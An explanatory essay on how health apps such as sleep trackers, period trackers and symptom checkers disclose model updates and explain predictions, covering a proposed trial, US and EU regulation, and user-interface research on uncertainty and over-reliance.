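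The opposite error, blaming an update for a real decline, could be more dangerous in health apps. Suppose that 1,000 people see their sleep scores fall after an update, 900 because of the new model and 100 because they are sleeping worse. Without a notice, the 900 may worry for no reason. If they are all told only that scores may change, the other 100 may dismiss a warning they needed. The carer who blamed a Fitbit update for a sister's long periods awake may have made this mistake. To avoid replacing one wrong conclusion with another, a notice has to include the size of the expected change.

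### A trial that would settle the matter

None of these experiments varied whether users of a health app were told about a change to its model. A company about to replace its sleep model could test this by randomly assigning half its users to get the new model at once and half to get it eight weeks later. Within each half, it would also randomly choose which users saw a notice beside their score.

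| | Notice | No notice |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Shows whether notice prevents false alarms | Shows how people react to an unannounced change |
| Old model | Shows whether notice causes needless doubt | Shows how people react to ordinary variation |

The notice could be honest in both groups that receive it if it said, for example, that the company is introducing a new model over eight weeks and that reported time awake may rise by about seven minutes after the switch. Another group could see one of their own nights scored by both the old and new models, to test whether the advantage of demonstrations in Solomon's game also holds in health apps.

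Whenever a user's score fell by more than a set amount, the app would prompt her to enter what she thought the cause was. Researchers would also record whether people changed their bedtime, contacted a doctor or stopped wearing the device. Some participants would need to wear equipment at home that measures brain waves, so that the researchers knew whose sleep had really worsened. A useful notice would reduce worry among people who were sleeping as before without reducing it among those who were sleeping worse.

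The trial would need a manageable number of people. If 30% of people blamed their health for a drop caused by an unannounced update, and a notice cut this to 20%, about 290 people in each of those two groups would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The trial would need more people to test whether the notice also led them to ignore real declines, which are rarer. It should include people with insomnia, because false sleep feedback has made such people feel more tired during the day. For the same reason, the researchers should watch the groups without a notice for signs of distress, and tell everyone about the update as soon as the eight weeks end.

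## Must a company explain a prediction or announce a change?

A company's duty to tell users about a new model depends mainly on what it sells the app for, and much less on how the app makes its predictions. If the company intends the app to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, regulators generally treat it as a medical device, and the company must meet testing and labelling requirements. If it sells the app for fitness, better sleep or general health, regulators usually treat it as a wellness product and do not apply those requirements.

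### Two apps, one fertile window

The app Natural Cycles uses body temperature and period dates to mark each day green, when pregnancy is unlikely, or red, when users need protection. In August 2018 it became the first app that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a company to market as a contraceptive. Under the federal regulation for such apps, the maker must test effectiveness in a clinical study and give users a summary of the results, with a comparison to other contraceptives. It must also tell them how to interpret the output and what can make it less accurate. But it doesn't have to explain why the app marked a particular day red.

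An ordinary period tracker may calculate a fertile window from the same period dates, but its maker has none of these duties if it markets the app only for following the cycle. Some of the women interviewed in New Zealand still relied on their trackers to avoid pregnancy. The legal test, however, is the use the company intends, which regulators judge largely by the company's claims. A disclaimer can therefore help keep an app from being regulated as a contraceptive even when people use it as one.

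The European Union defines medical devices slightly differently. Its main law on them, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), excludes lifestyle and well-being software but includes products for the "control or support of conception". A tracker marketed to people trying for a baby could therefore be a medical device even if it makes no claim about disease.

Symptom checkers are harder to present as wellness products because they are designed to deal with illness. But the FDA said in the 2022 edition of its policy on device software that it did not intend to enforce its requirements on apps that match a checklist of symptoms to possible conditions.

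### What the American wellness policy leaves out

American law does not count software as a medical device if it is intended to support a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. This exclusion covers only software, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026). For other wellness products, such as a band that measures the pulse, the FDA merely chooses not to enforce its rules.

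The current policy is the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced a 2019 version on 6 January 2026. It lists sleep management, stress management and physical fitness among the wellness purposes. Menstruation is not on the list, so makers of period trackers have to rely on the general wording. One of the FDA's examples is a wrist-worn product that closely resembles a commercial recovery tracker. It assesses activity and recovery and reports hours slept, sleep quality, pulse rate and blood pressure. The FDA accepts it as a low-risk wellness product if the maker has validated the blood pressure values.

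That condition exists because doctors use blood pressure readings. A recovery score has no clinical counterpart, so the maker doesn't have to validate it. The FDA also doesn't ask companies in the policy to explain an output or announce a change. It warns that a product covered by the policy has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective, but few users will read guidance written for industry.

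A company could lose its wellness status by giving some useful explanations. A wellness app can relate a result to sleep, activity, stress or recovery, and can suggest that seeing a professional could help, but it cannot name a disease or call the result abnormal. If a user's resting heart rate jumps and her heart rate variability drops, the app can tell her that her body seems strained. If it told her that she might be coming down with flu, the FDA could treat the app as a medical device. Companies that want to avoid regulation therefore have a reason to keep their explanations vague.

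### Updates to an authorised device

A company normally needs the FDA's permission to change an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, it can get permission for a set of future changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, the tests each one must pass and the risks. The current guidance on these plans is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025.

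In the previous edition, from December 2024, the FDA recommended that companies tell users in the labelling that the device uses machine learning, has such a plan and may perform differently after an update. It also recommended that companies describe changes as they make them, summarise how well the device now performs and state how users will learn of changes, for example through new instructions or a version history. The current edition keeps this advice, according to a summary by two lawyers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

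"Should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation. Congress has authorized the FDA to require labelling that keeps a device safe to use as it changes, and notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan. The notification power therefore applies to failures, and users whose app works as planned have no general right to be told about each update.

A recommendation can still become binding if a company commits to it in a plan that the FDA authorises. For example, if a company commits in its plan to showing users a message after every update and then skips the message, the FDA would generally treat that departure from the plan as a violation of device law. Users can't enforce the commitment under that law, because only the government can enforce it.

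A version history would satisfy the recommendation, even one as easy to miss as WHOOP's list of updates. The plans also cover only changes big enough to need permission. The company documents smaller changes in its own records, which are open to inspectors but not users. In slides about generative AI devices for mental health, the FDA (2025) listed as open questions how labelling would keep up with automatic changes and what notification would be appropriate.

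The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, published jointly with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024, comes closer to what a lay user might want. The regulators recommend disclosing known failure modes, confidence intervals and groups that are poorly represented in the training data. They consider it valuable to explain how a model reached an output when this information is "available and easily understood", and they suggest timely notifications of updates. They count patients among the people who need this information. But these are principles of good practice for medical devices and create no duties. A company could also follow them all without giving reasons for its predictions if nobody can explain its model.

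American law gives companies a stronger incentive to explain software to doctors than to patients. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, warns that the more a product is a "black box" to health professionals, the greater the risk that the FDA will call it a medical device. Software that advises professionals can be exempt from that classification, but a symptom checker for the public can't, however well the company explains its results to patients.

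### Is a prediction a decision?

In the EU, people can demand an explanation of some automated decisions, whether or not a medical device is involved. If a person subject to such a decision asks, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the company to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A company might meet this requirement by showing how far different data would have changed the result, but not by providing just a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. If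 a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

In the terms used for app explanations, the Court required a faithful explanation and suggested a counterfactual one. If the ruling applied to period trackers, their makers could no longer refuse to explain a prediction just by calling the algorithm commercially sensitive.

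Whether the right to an explanation applies depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A recovery score is fully automated, but it's less clear whether it is a decision with such effects. In a credit case, C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a score can itself be a decision if a third party, such as a bank, draws strongly on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. Usually no third party uses a health app's prediction, and the user decides for herself what to do with it.

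A prediction shown only to the user probably falls outside Article 22, because the article protects people from being subject to a decision, and it is a stretch to say that someone is subject to advice she can ignore. In practice, though, she may follow a symptom checker's advice to stay at home as readily as a bank follows a credit score, and she could lose far more than a phone contract. The case for applying the article would be stronger if the app acted on its own prediction, for instance by refusing her an appointment. Both rulings concerned credit scores, so they don't settle the matter for health apps.

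In any case, a user has the right to ask for a copy of her personal data, which normally includes scores the company has inferred about her. The company generally has a month to respond. If it recalculated her past scores but kept the originals, she could ask for both.

### The AI Act's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act sets requirements according to risk. In July 2026, an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. One reason was that technical standards arrived late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

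| Date | What applies | Health apps affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Companies must ensure that people know they are interacting with AI | Chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Generative systems already on sale before August must mark their output as AI-generated in a form that machines can detect | Chatbots that generate text |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for a list of sensitive uses, such as emergency patient triage | Few consumer apps |
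| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Medical devices that need an outside assessment, such as contraceptive apps |

Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duty to disclose AI was not deferred. The duty doesn't require a company to explain a chatbot's answer, and it doesn't cover a period date or a recovery score that simply appears on a screen. An app that only averages past cycles may not count as AI.

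Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation, but only of significant decisions that an organisation bases on a system from the list of sensitive uses. This would include an insurer's use of AI to price health cover. Medical devices become high-risk by a different route, so the right does not cover them unless they are also on the list. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but it will have little effect before December 2027, when the rules that define the listed systems as high-risk start to apply.

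The list also includes emotion recognition from biometric data. A watch that inferred its wearer's mood from her pulse might be high-risk, but one that inferred fatigue probably wouldn't be, because the Act's preamble treats fatigue as a physical state. Period trackers that predict moods from dates don't use biometric data.

Makers of high-risk systems will have to supply instructions that help "deployers" interpret the output and that describe any changes planned in advance. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. This Act would entitle a hospital to these instructions, but not a woman using the same app at home.

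Apps already on the market when the high-risk rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to present a change as minor. The rules could also become weaker for medical devices. The European Commission can limit requirements that duplicate existing product law, and its December 2025 *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* would change the Act's list of product laws as part of a reform of the medical device rules.

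### Two European duties that do concern changes

EU medical device law requires a new product identifier when a new or modified algorithm changes how software performs or interprets data. The app must display its identifier somewhere accessible, such as the "About" screen. This requirement exists so that regulators and others can trace products, and a user would learn of a change this way only by noticing that a long number was different.

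Consumer law is more useful to a lay user. Article 19 of Directive 2019/770 covers digital services that a company supplies over a period of time. If the company changes the service beyond what is needed to keep it as promised, it must inform consumers clearly, and the contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. If the change harms a consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must tell her in advance, and she can cancel free of charge within 30 days unless she is allowed to keep the old version. The directive covers many free apps that collect personal data, and medical apps available without a prescription.

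A new scoring formula may or may not count as such a change. A company could argue that it was only keeping the score accurate, as promised. A user could answer that she had paid for scores she could compare from month to month. If the app comes with a watch that can't work without it, the app falls under a different directive, on the sale of goods, which has no equivalent rule.

### A recovery score that changes overnight

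Suppose a company sells a recovery app by subscription in Ohio and France, markets it for fitness, and lets people use it with any watch. On Monday, a user in each place sees a score of 74. That night, the company replaces the model on its servers without telling anyone. Both users sleep as well as they did the night before, but on Tuesday they see a score of 61.

| Rule | Status | Owed to | Does it apply? |
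|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on change plans | Recommendations, unless written into an authorised plan | Users, through labelling, and the FDA | No, the app is not a device |
| Joint principles of 2024 | Good practice | Patients, clinicians and others | No, for the same reason |
| GDPR right to meaningful information | Binding | The person affected | Probably not, in France |
| AI Act duty to disclose AI | Binding | People who interact with the AI | Only to a coaching chatbot, in France |
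| AI Act instructions for high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployers | No |
| Directive 2019/770 | Binding through national law | Consumers | Arguably, in France |

FDA rules give the user in Ohio no right to a notice. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against deceptive business practices. The company would be at risk if it advertised the scores as comparable over time while knowing they weren't, but it would be harder to challenge if it had only stayed silent.

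The user in France has a reasonable claim to a clear notice. But the company might satisfy that claim with an email announcing an improved recovery score, without telling her that the new model had lowered hers by 13 points. Neither user could demand the reasons for the score of 61.

These answers could change if the company began to advertise low scores as an early warning of infection, because the app would then probably become a medical device in both places.

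Or suppose a haulage firm in France automatically took drivers off the day's rota if they scored below 65. A driver who scored 74 on Monday and 61 on Tuesday because of a software update would lose a day's work. The score would determine a decision that significantly affected him, so he could demand an explanation under the GDPR. Under the ruling in C-203/22, he could find out how his data had led to the 61, and perhaps how much more sleep would have kept him on the rota. It is less certain that he could find out the same data would have scored 74 the day before, because the Court considered the effect of different data, not of a different model.

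## How can explanations be designed for people without expertise?

Even where the law entitles users to an explanation, it leaves most of the wording and layout to the company. Researchers have proposed many designs for people without training but have tested fewer of them, usually on small groups and with prototypes instead of commercial apps.

### Ranges, bars and past mistakes

A single predicted date doesn't show how far off it could be. An app could show a range of dates, shading that fades towards the less likely days, or a bar for each day. Schneider, Wayrauther and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Fertility Prognosis*, tried bars and percentages with nine women for four weeks, using the women's own data.

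All nine women already used a vaginal sensor that took their temperature every five minutes. From these readings, its maker could detect ovulation after it had happened. In the prototype, bars showed the chance of conceiving on each day, which never rose above 30%. A separate percentage, coloured like a traffic light, showed how accurate the predicted ovulation day was likely to be. For past cycles, the women could see the predicted fertile days alongside those the sensor had detected.

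The women had the most trouble with the accuracy percentage. Two thirds needed an explanation of it, and only four noticed the colours. One saw an accuracy of 10% next to a 17% chance of conceiving and took this to mean a low risk of pregnancy. She later realised that the low accuracy made the risk higher, because the fertile days could easily fall elsewhere.

Five women also drew conclusions about their health from the percentage. One who was trying to conceive felt hopeful when it rose from 20% to 30%, and said a fall would be "a slap in the face". But the figure reflected how much her past ovulation dates had varied, not her chances of having a child. Women who relied on the predictions for contraception used the percentage to decide how cautious to be. One felt safe at 92% and allowed extra days of caution at 70%, which is sensible. Another decided to rely on any prediction of at least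 80%, although a figure calculated from past cycles can't account for a future month of illness or stress. Schneider and colleagues advise against showing accuracy in this form.

The women found past mistakes easier to understand. Seven liked comparing predicted and detected days, and the comparison didn't seem to upset anyone. One had relied on the predictions for two years and continued to when the screen showed 30% accuracy, but after seeing the misses she admitted that relying on them was "dangerous". Another, who was trying to conceive, trusted the forecast less after seeing its misses and checked that day's temperature-based estimate instead. The estimate showed she was fertile eight days before the predicted ovulation, and she became pregnant.

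The women came to trust the forecast less but the company more. This should interest companies that are afraid to admit errors, but the study had only nine volunteers, who were recruited through the sensor's maker and were probably well disposed to begin with.

An ordinary tracker can copy this display for periods, but not for ovulation, which it never detects. The invented user's cycles lasted 27, 30, 28, 33 and 27 days. If her app had averaged the cycles logged so far and rounded to whole days, its last four predictions would have been off by 3, 1, 5 and 3 days. The screen could read: "Next period: around 30 March. Your last four periods came 3 days after the predicted date, 1 day before, 5 days after and 3 days before." She can use this to plan, and it attributes the errors to the forecast rather than to her body.

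The evidence on shading is weaker. Schneider's team cite research that found fading colours suitable for showing uncertainty about time, but didn't use such colours in their own work. The Kaya experiment didn't test its colour gradient separately.

### A short reason, with more on request

Long explanations overload people, so a designer might show one line and put the rest behind a button. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker tested parts of this idea with a gauge that rated how positive a piece of writing was. The gauge used a real model that gave individual words positive or negative weights, unlike the random gauge in Springer's other study. One version showed only the overall rating, and the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating.

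Before trying the two versions, 74 people expected the one with coloured words to be more accurate. Afterwards, they split evenly over which they would use again, and their trust in the two did not differ significantly. Thirteen found the colours distracting, although a workload questionnaire showed no difference. Others lost confidence because the model had treated a particular word, such as "isolated", as unimportant. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain version thought it considered the whole text, but both versions used the same model, which analysed only single words. They preferred the plain version partly because they could not see its limits.

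In a second study with 12 students, half saw the coloured words only after pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several students wanted to see only the few words that mattered most. One wanted to press the button again, although it showed nothing more, and hoped for "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does".

Springer and Whittaker propose that users open an explanation one layer at a time, with each press revealing more. The first layer is a sentence, followed by the inputs that most affected the prediction, then the remaining inputs, and finally how the model was built. For a prediction of disease risk, the last layer could also let users change an input and see how the result changes. Springer and Whittaker did not test this as a complete design. Zhou and colleagues recommend the same approach for period trackers, and *Operationalizing Transparency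 in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design* (Muralidhar, 2025) applies it to AI systems that respond to prompts.

A weakness of putting explanations behind a button is that people have to press it. Most of Schneider's participants never opened the help page, even though they needed more information, and some who did couldn't find what they wanted. Her team recommends putting the explanation beside the figure it explains.

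The first layer therefore has to be safe for someone who reads nothing else. *Progressive Disclosure* suggests that simplified feedback, which hides possible errors, may help beginners form a rough idea of how a system works. I would not apply that to health apps. The gauge was off by about 16 points out of 100 on average, so a person who saw a rating of 60 and pressed nothing would not know that 44 or 76 was just as plausible. An app can explain its rating later, but it should show the likely size of its error immediately.

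### Answers to the question the user has in mind

Users may read the same prediction with different worries.

*Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* (2024) points out that patients may have a partial or completely wrong mental picture of how a risk model works, or none at all. It calls for research on the problem but doesn't test a design.

After giving its result, a symptom checker could ask "Were you afraid it was something else?" and offer a list of illnesses. If the result is migraine and the user picks stroke, the app could show which of her answers made a stroke less likely and which relevant questions it never asked. It needs to show both, because an app that never asked about weakness in one arm has no basis for reassuring her. Many people in Woodcock's experiment feared that the chatbot had missed something serious, but the researchers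 chose the illness in each counterfactual, so letting users name the alternative is still a proposal. A chatbot could do this more flexibly than a menu, though the reasons it gives might not match the actual calculation.

In one study from the review by He and colleagues, researchers compiled a library of what users need from medical explanations and designed a self-diagnosis system for heart recordings around it.

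A user's goal also helps show what she wants to know. Two of Schneider's participants thought the chance of conceiving was irrelevant to contraception because they only wanted to know whether they needed protection. Schneider's team suggest giving people who use an app for contraception prominent warnings about unreliable predictions, while sparing women who are trying to conceive the stress of these warnings. But some of the women interviewed in New Zealand relied on a tracker to avoid pregnancy without thinking of it as contraception, so they might never choose the setting that turns the warnings on.

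### Thinking before looking

Zhou and colleagues propose that period trackers ask users to log how they feel before showing a prediction, so that the prediction can't shape the entry. They also suggest listing symptoms in the same order every time, letting users write their own labels, and perhaps fading predictions in and out to keep people from depending on them. They haven't tested these ideas, which build on an experiment about making people think first.

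In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and choose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some rounds people worked alone, and in others they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the remaining rounds they had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

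| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Extra step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The extra step reduced over-reliance, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people still did much worse than without AI. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that accuracy on meals with correct suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%. The drop could be due to chance, or people may have rejected some correct suggestions along with the wrong ones.

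The three extra steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. People found these designs more complex, which may explain why companies avoid them. With the extra steps, people who enjoy effortful thinking got the whole task right 11% of the time when the AI was wrong, up from 2%, while the others did not improve significantly on that measure.

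A sleep app could use this idea by asking "How rested do you feel?" before showing the score. The score then couldn't influence the user's answer, but it might still affect how she feels later in the day. In the experiment with false sleep feedback, people with insomnia rated themselves just before they saw the result, and the result still affected how they felt by evening. For someone who reacts strongly to scores, hiding them may work better than delaying them.

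### Corrections and an off switch

A user who disagrees with a mood prediction may have no way to tell the app. One of Zhou's interviewees ended up changing her period dates to fit her moods for this reason. Zhou's team propose that apps invite feedback on their predictions. An expert interviewed by Islam and colleagues similarly criticized an app that reminded users to drink water every hour but never asked whether they had.

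A feedback button should have a visible effect. *Progressive Disclosure* cites research in which people were more satisfied with a news feed when it had controls, even though the controls did nothing, so satisfaction alone won't show whether a correction works. Suppose the invented user adds the period she forgot to log. The app could respond: "We replaced one 57-day cycle with two cycles of 27 and 30 days. Your next period is now due around 30 March, not 6 April." Feedback on a mood should not change the predicted dates. The app should also interpret such feedback carefully, because a user who gets a headache after reading a prediction of one will probably mark it correct, even if reading it contributed to the headache.

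Some people would prefer not to see certain predictions. One of Zhou's interviewees avoided mood predictions because they might make her feel worse, but a predicted period date could still have been useful to her. Separate switches would let her turn off mood predictions and keep period dates.

### When the cycle is irregular

For users with irregular cycles, Zhou and colleagues propose a note in the settings saying that predictions may be inaccurate for them, with an option to turn predictions off. The proposal addresses both the wrong dates and users' feeling that their bodies are at fault, but it has not been tested. The settings are also a poor place for the note, given how few people opened Schneider's help page.

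The warning could replace the predicted date. For the woman whose cycles lasted 24, 41, 30, 52 and 33 days, a range would span four weeks, which is too wide to plan around. Her screen might read: "Cycle day 40. Your recent cycles lasted between 24 and 52 days. This app can't predict a useful date from them." This wording uses a plain day count, which the diarist with PCOS preferred to "late", and attributes the limit to the app.

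The app should also let her record a known reason, such as perimenopause, so that it doesn't keep advising her to see a doctor about it. Turning predictions off must not delete her records, which she may need for a diagnosis. But an off switch doesn't give her a better forecast, and Zhou's team also want researchers to develop models that suit more kinds of bodies.

### Pictures, speech and local languages

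Written explanations exclude people who have difficulty reading. To learn what users in Bangladesh might need, Islam and colleagues combined their survey of 137 people with interviews and a focus group involving six researchers in explainable AI, four developers and ten doctors.

Users wanted to know which symptoms had led to the advice, what sources supported it, and what its risks and benefits were. Many also wanted a doctor to confirm it. The experts recommended short reasons, case stories and, for people with low literacy, images or video. One expert dismissed two common technical methods for explaining models as "for developers, not for users". The developers suggested a button for longer answers and a choice of text, pictures or audio. The doctors wanted a few likely diagnoses with reasons rather than a list of 20.

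Ratings did not differ significantly between the three apps, although their makers use different techniques. Islam's team conclude that users care about clear results and human confirmation rather than the technology. That is plausible, but each person tried only one app, and nearly half had never used a health app before. The ratings reflect first impressions, so they are weak evidence about what people would need after a year.

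The team's framework calls for human oversight, visible reasoning, personal context, local language and culture, and honest signals of uncertainty. They haven't tested it in an app. All the apps in the study were in English, so everyone surveyed could read English, and most were students. The recommendations for people with low literacy therefore come from experts. A proper test would be to play people with low literacy a spoken explanation, then ask them what they would do next and when they would ignore the app.

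### A doctor's name on the result

Several experts in Islam's study wanted apps to attribute advice to doctors. One said that people trust advice more when it comes from a doctor, and that nobody will trust it from a developer. Another pointed out that many people with low literacy in Bangladesh don't trust doctors either, so attributing advice to doctors may not increase their trust.

In the dosing experiment by Tao and colleagues, expert support made students follow the advice more often, but this doesn't show that they judged correctly which advice to follow. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which people who dislike effortful thinking rely more on surface cues such as a source's authority. A doctor's name may therefore be most persuasive to the people least likely to check the reasons.

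Whether attribution improves judgement depends on what the doctor did. Suppose 80 of an app's 100 results are right. If all 100 carry the label "Developed with doctors", the label doesn't help users find the 20 wrong ones. But if doctors review every result, approve the 80 right ones and catch 15 of the wrong ones, only 85 carry a label, and 94% of those are right. Users who follow the label would then be using good judgement, even if they skipped the explanation.

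A label about a doctor's involvement should specify what the doctor reviewed, for example "A doctor reviewed the questions in this app" or "Dr Rahman read your answers today". Individual review is expensive, and one developer asked why anyone would use AI if it needed professionals too. Some doctors also warned that they couldn't make a diagnosis without an examination. If a developer can't afford individual review, the label shouldn't imply that a doctor has seen the user's case.

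### A notice for a changed score

The following notice for a sleep score is an illustration derived from the evidence, not a tested design. The numbers are invented.

| Question | Wording beside the score |
|---|---|
| What changed? | We changed how we calculate your sleep score on 3 March. The new method finds more short periods awake, but it also mistakes a little more sleep for time awake. |
| Why? | It agreed more closely with sleep laboratory recordings in our tests. |
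| How does it affect me? | Your score last night was 64. The old method would have given 71. On your last 30 nights, the new method scored 5 to 9 points lower. |
| Did my past scores change? | No. A line on your chart marks 3 March. Don't compare scores across it. |
| Is my health in question? | The new method can explain a drop of 5 to 9 points. It can't explain a larger one. This score can't show whether you are ill or well. If you feel unwell or keep sleeping badly, talk to a doctor, whatever your score. |

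Comparing the old and new methods' scores for the same night helps separate a software change from a change in sleep. If the user normally scored about 80, her new score of 64 is a fall of 16 points. The old method would have given her 71, so the new method accounts for seven of those points. But 71 would also have been low for her, so she probably did sleep worse.

The notice is too long for a watch, which might show only "New scoring method. The same sleep now scores about 7 points lower. Tap for details." Kizilcec's grading experiment offers some support for keeping it short, since a brief description worked better than the full figures for disappointed students. The first screen can leave out background, such as the laboratory comparison, but it should include anything that would change what the user does, such as the size of the shift.

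Reassurance is harder to get right. After an update, "Your sleep hasn't changed" would calm most people but mislead those whose sleep really had got worse. The company can't know which group a user belongs to, so it can honestly reassure them only about the part of the drop it can calculate. Candour can also distress users, as it did the woman who dreaded a falling accuracy figure. Designers can reduce that distress by presenting errors as the app's past misses instead of a grade for the user. They should show errors when a prediction guides contraception, even if the news is unwelcome, but could leave them out when it concerns only tomorrow's mood.
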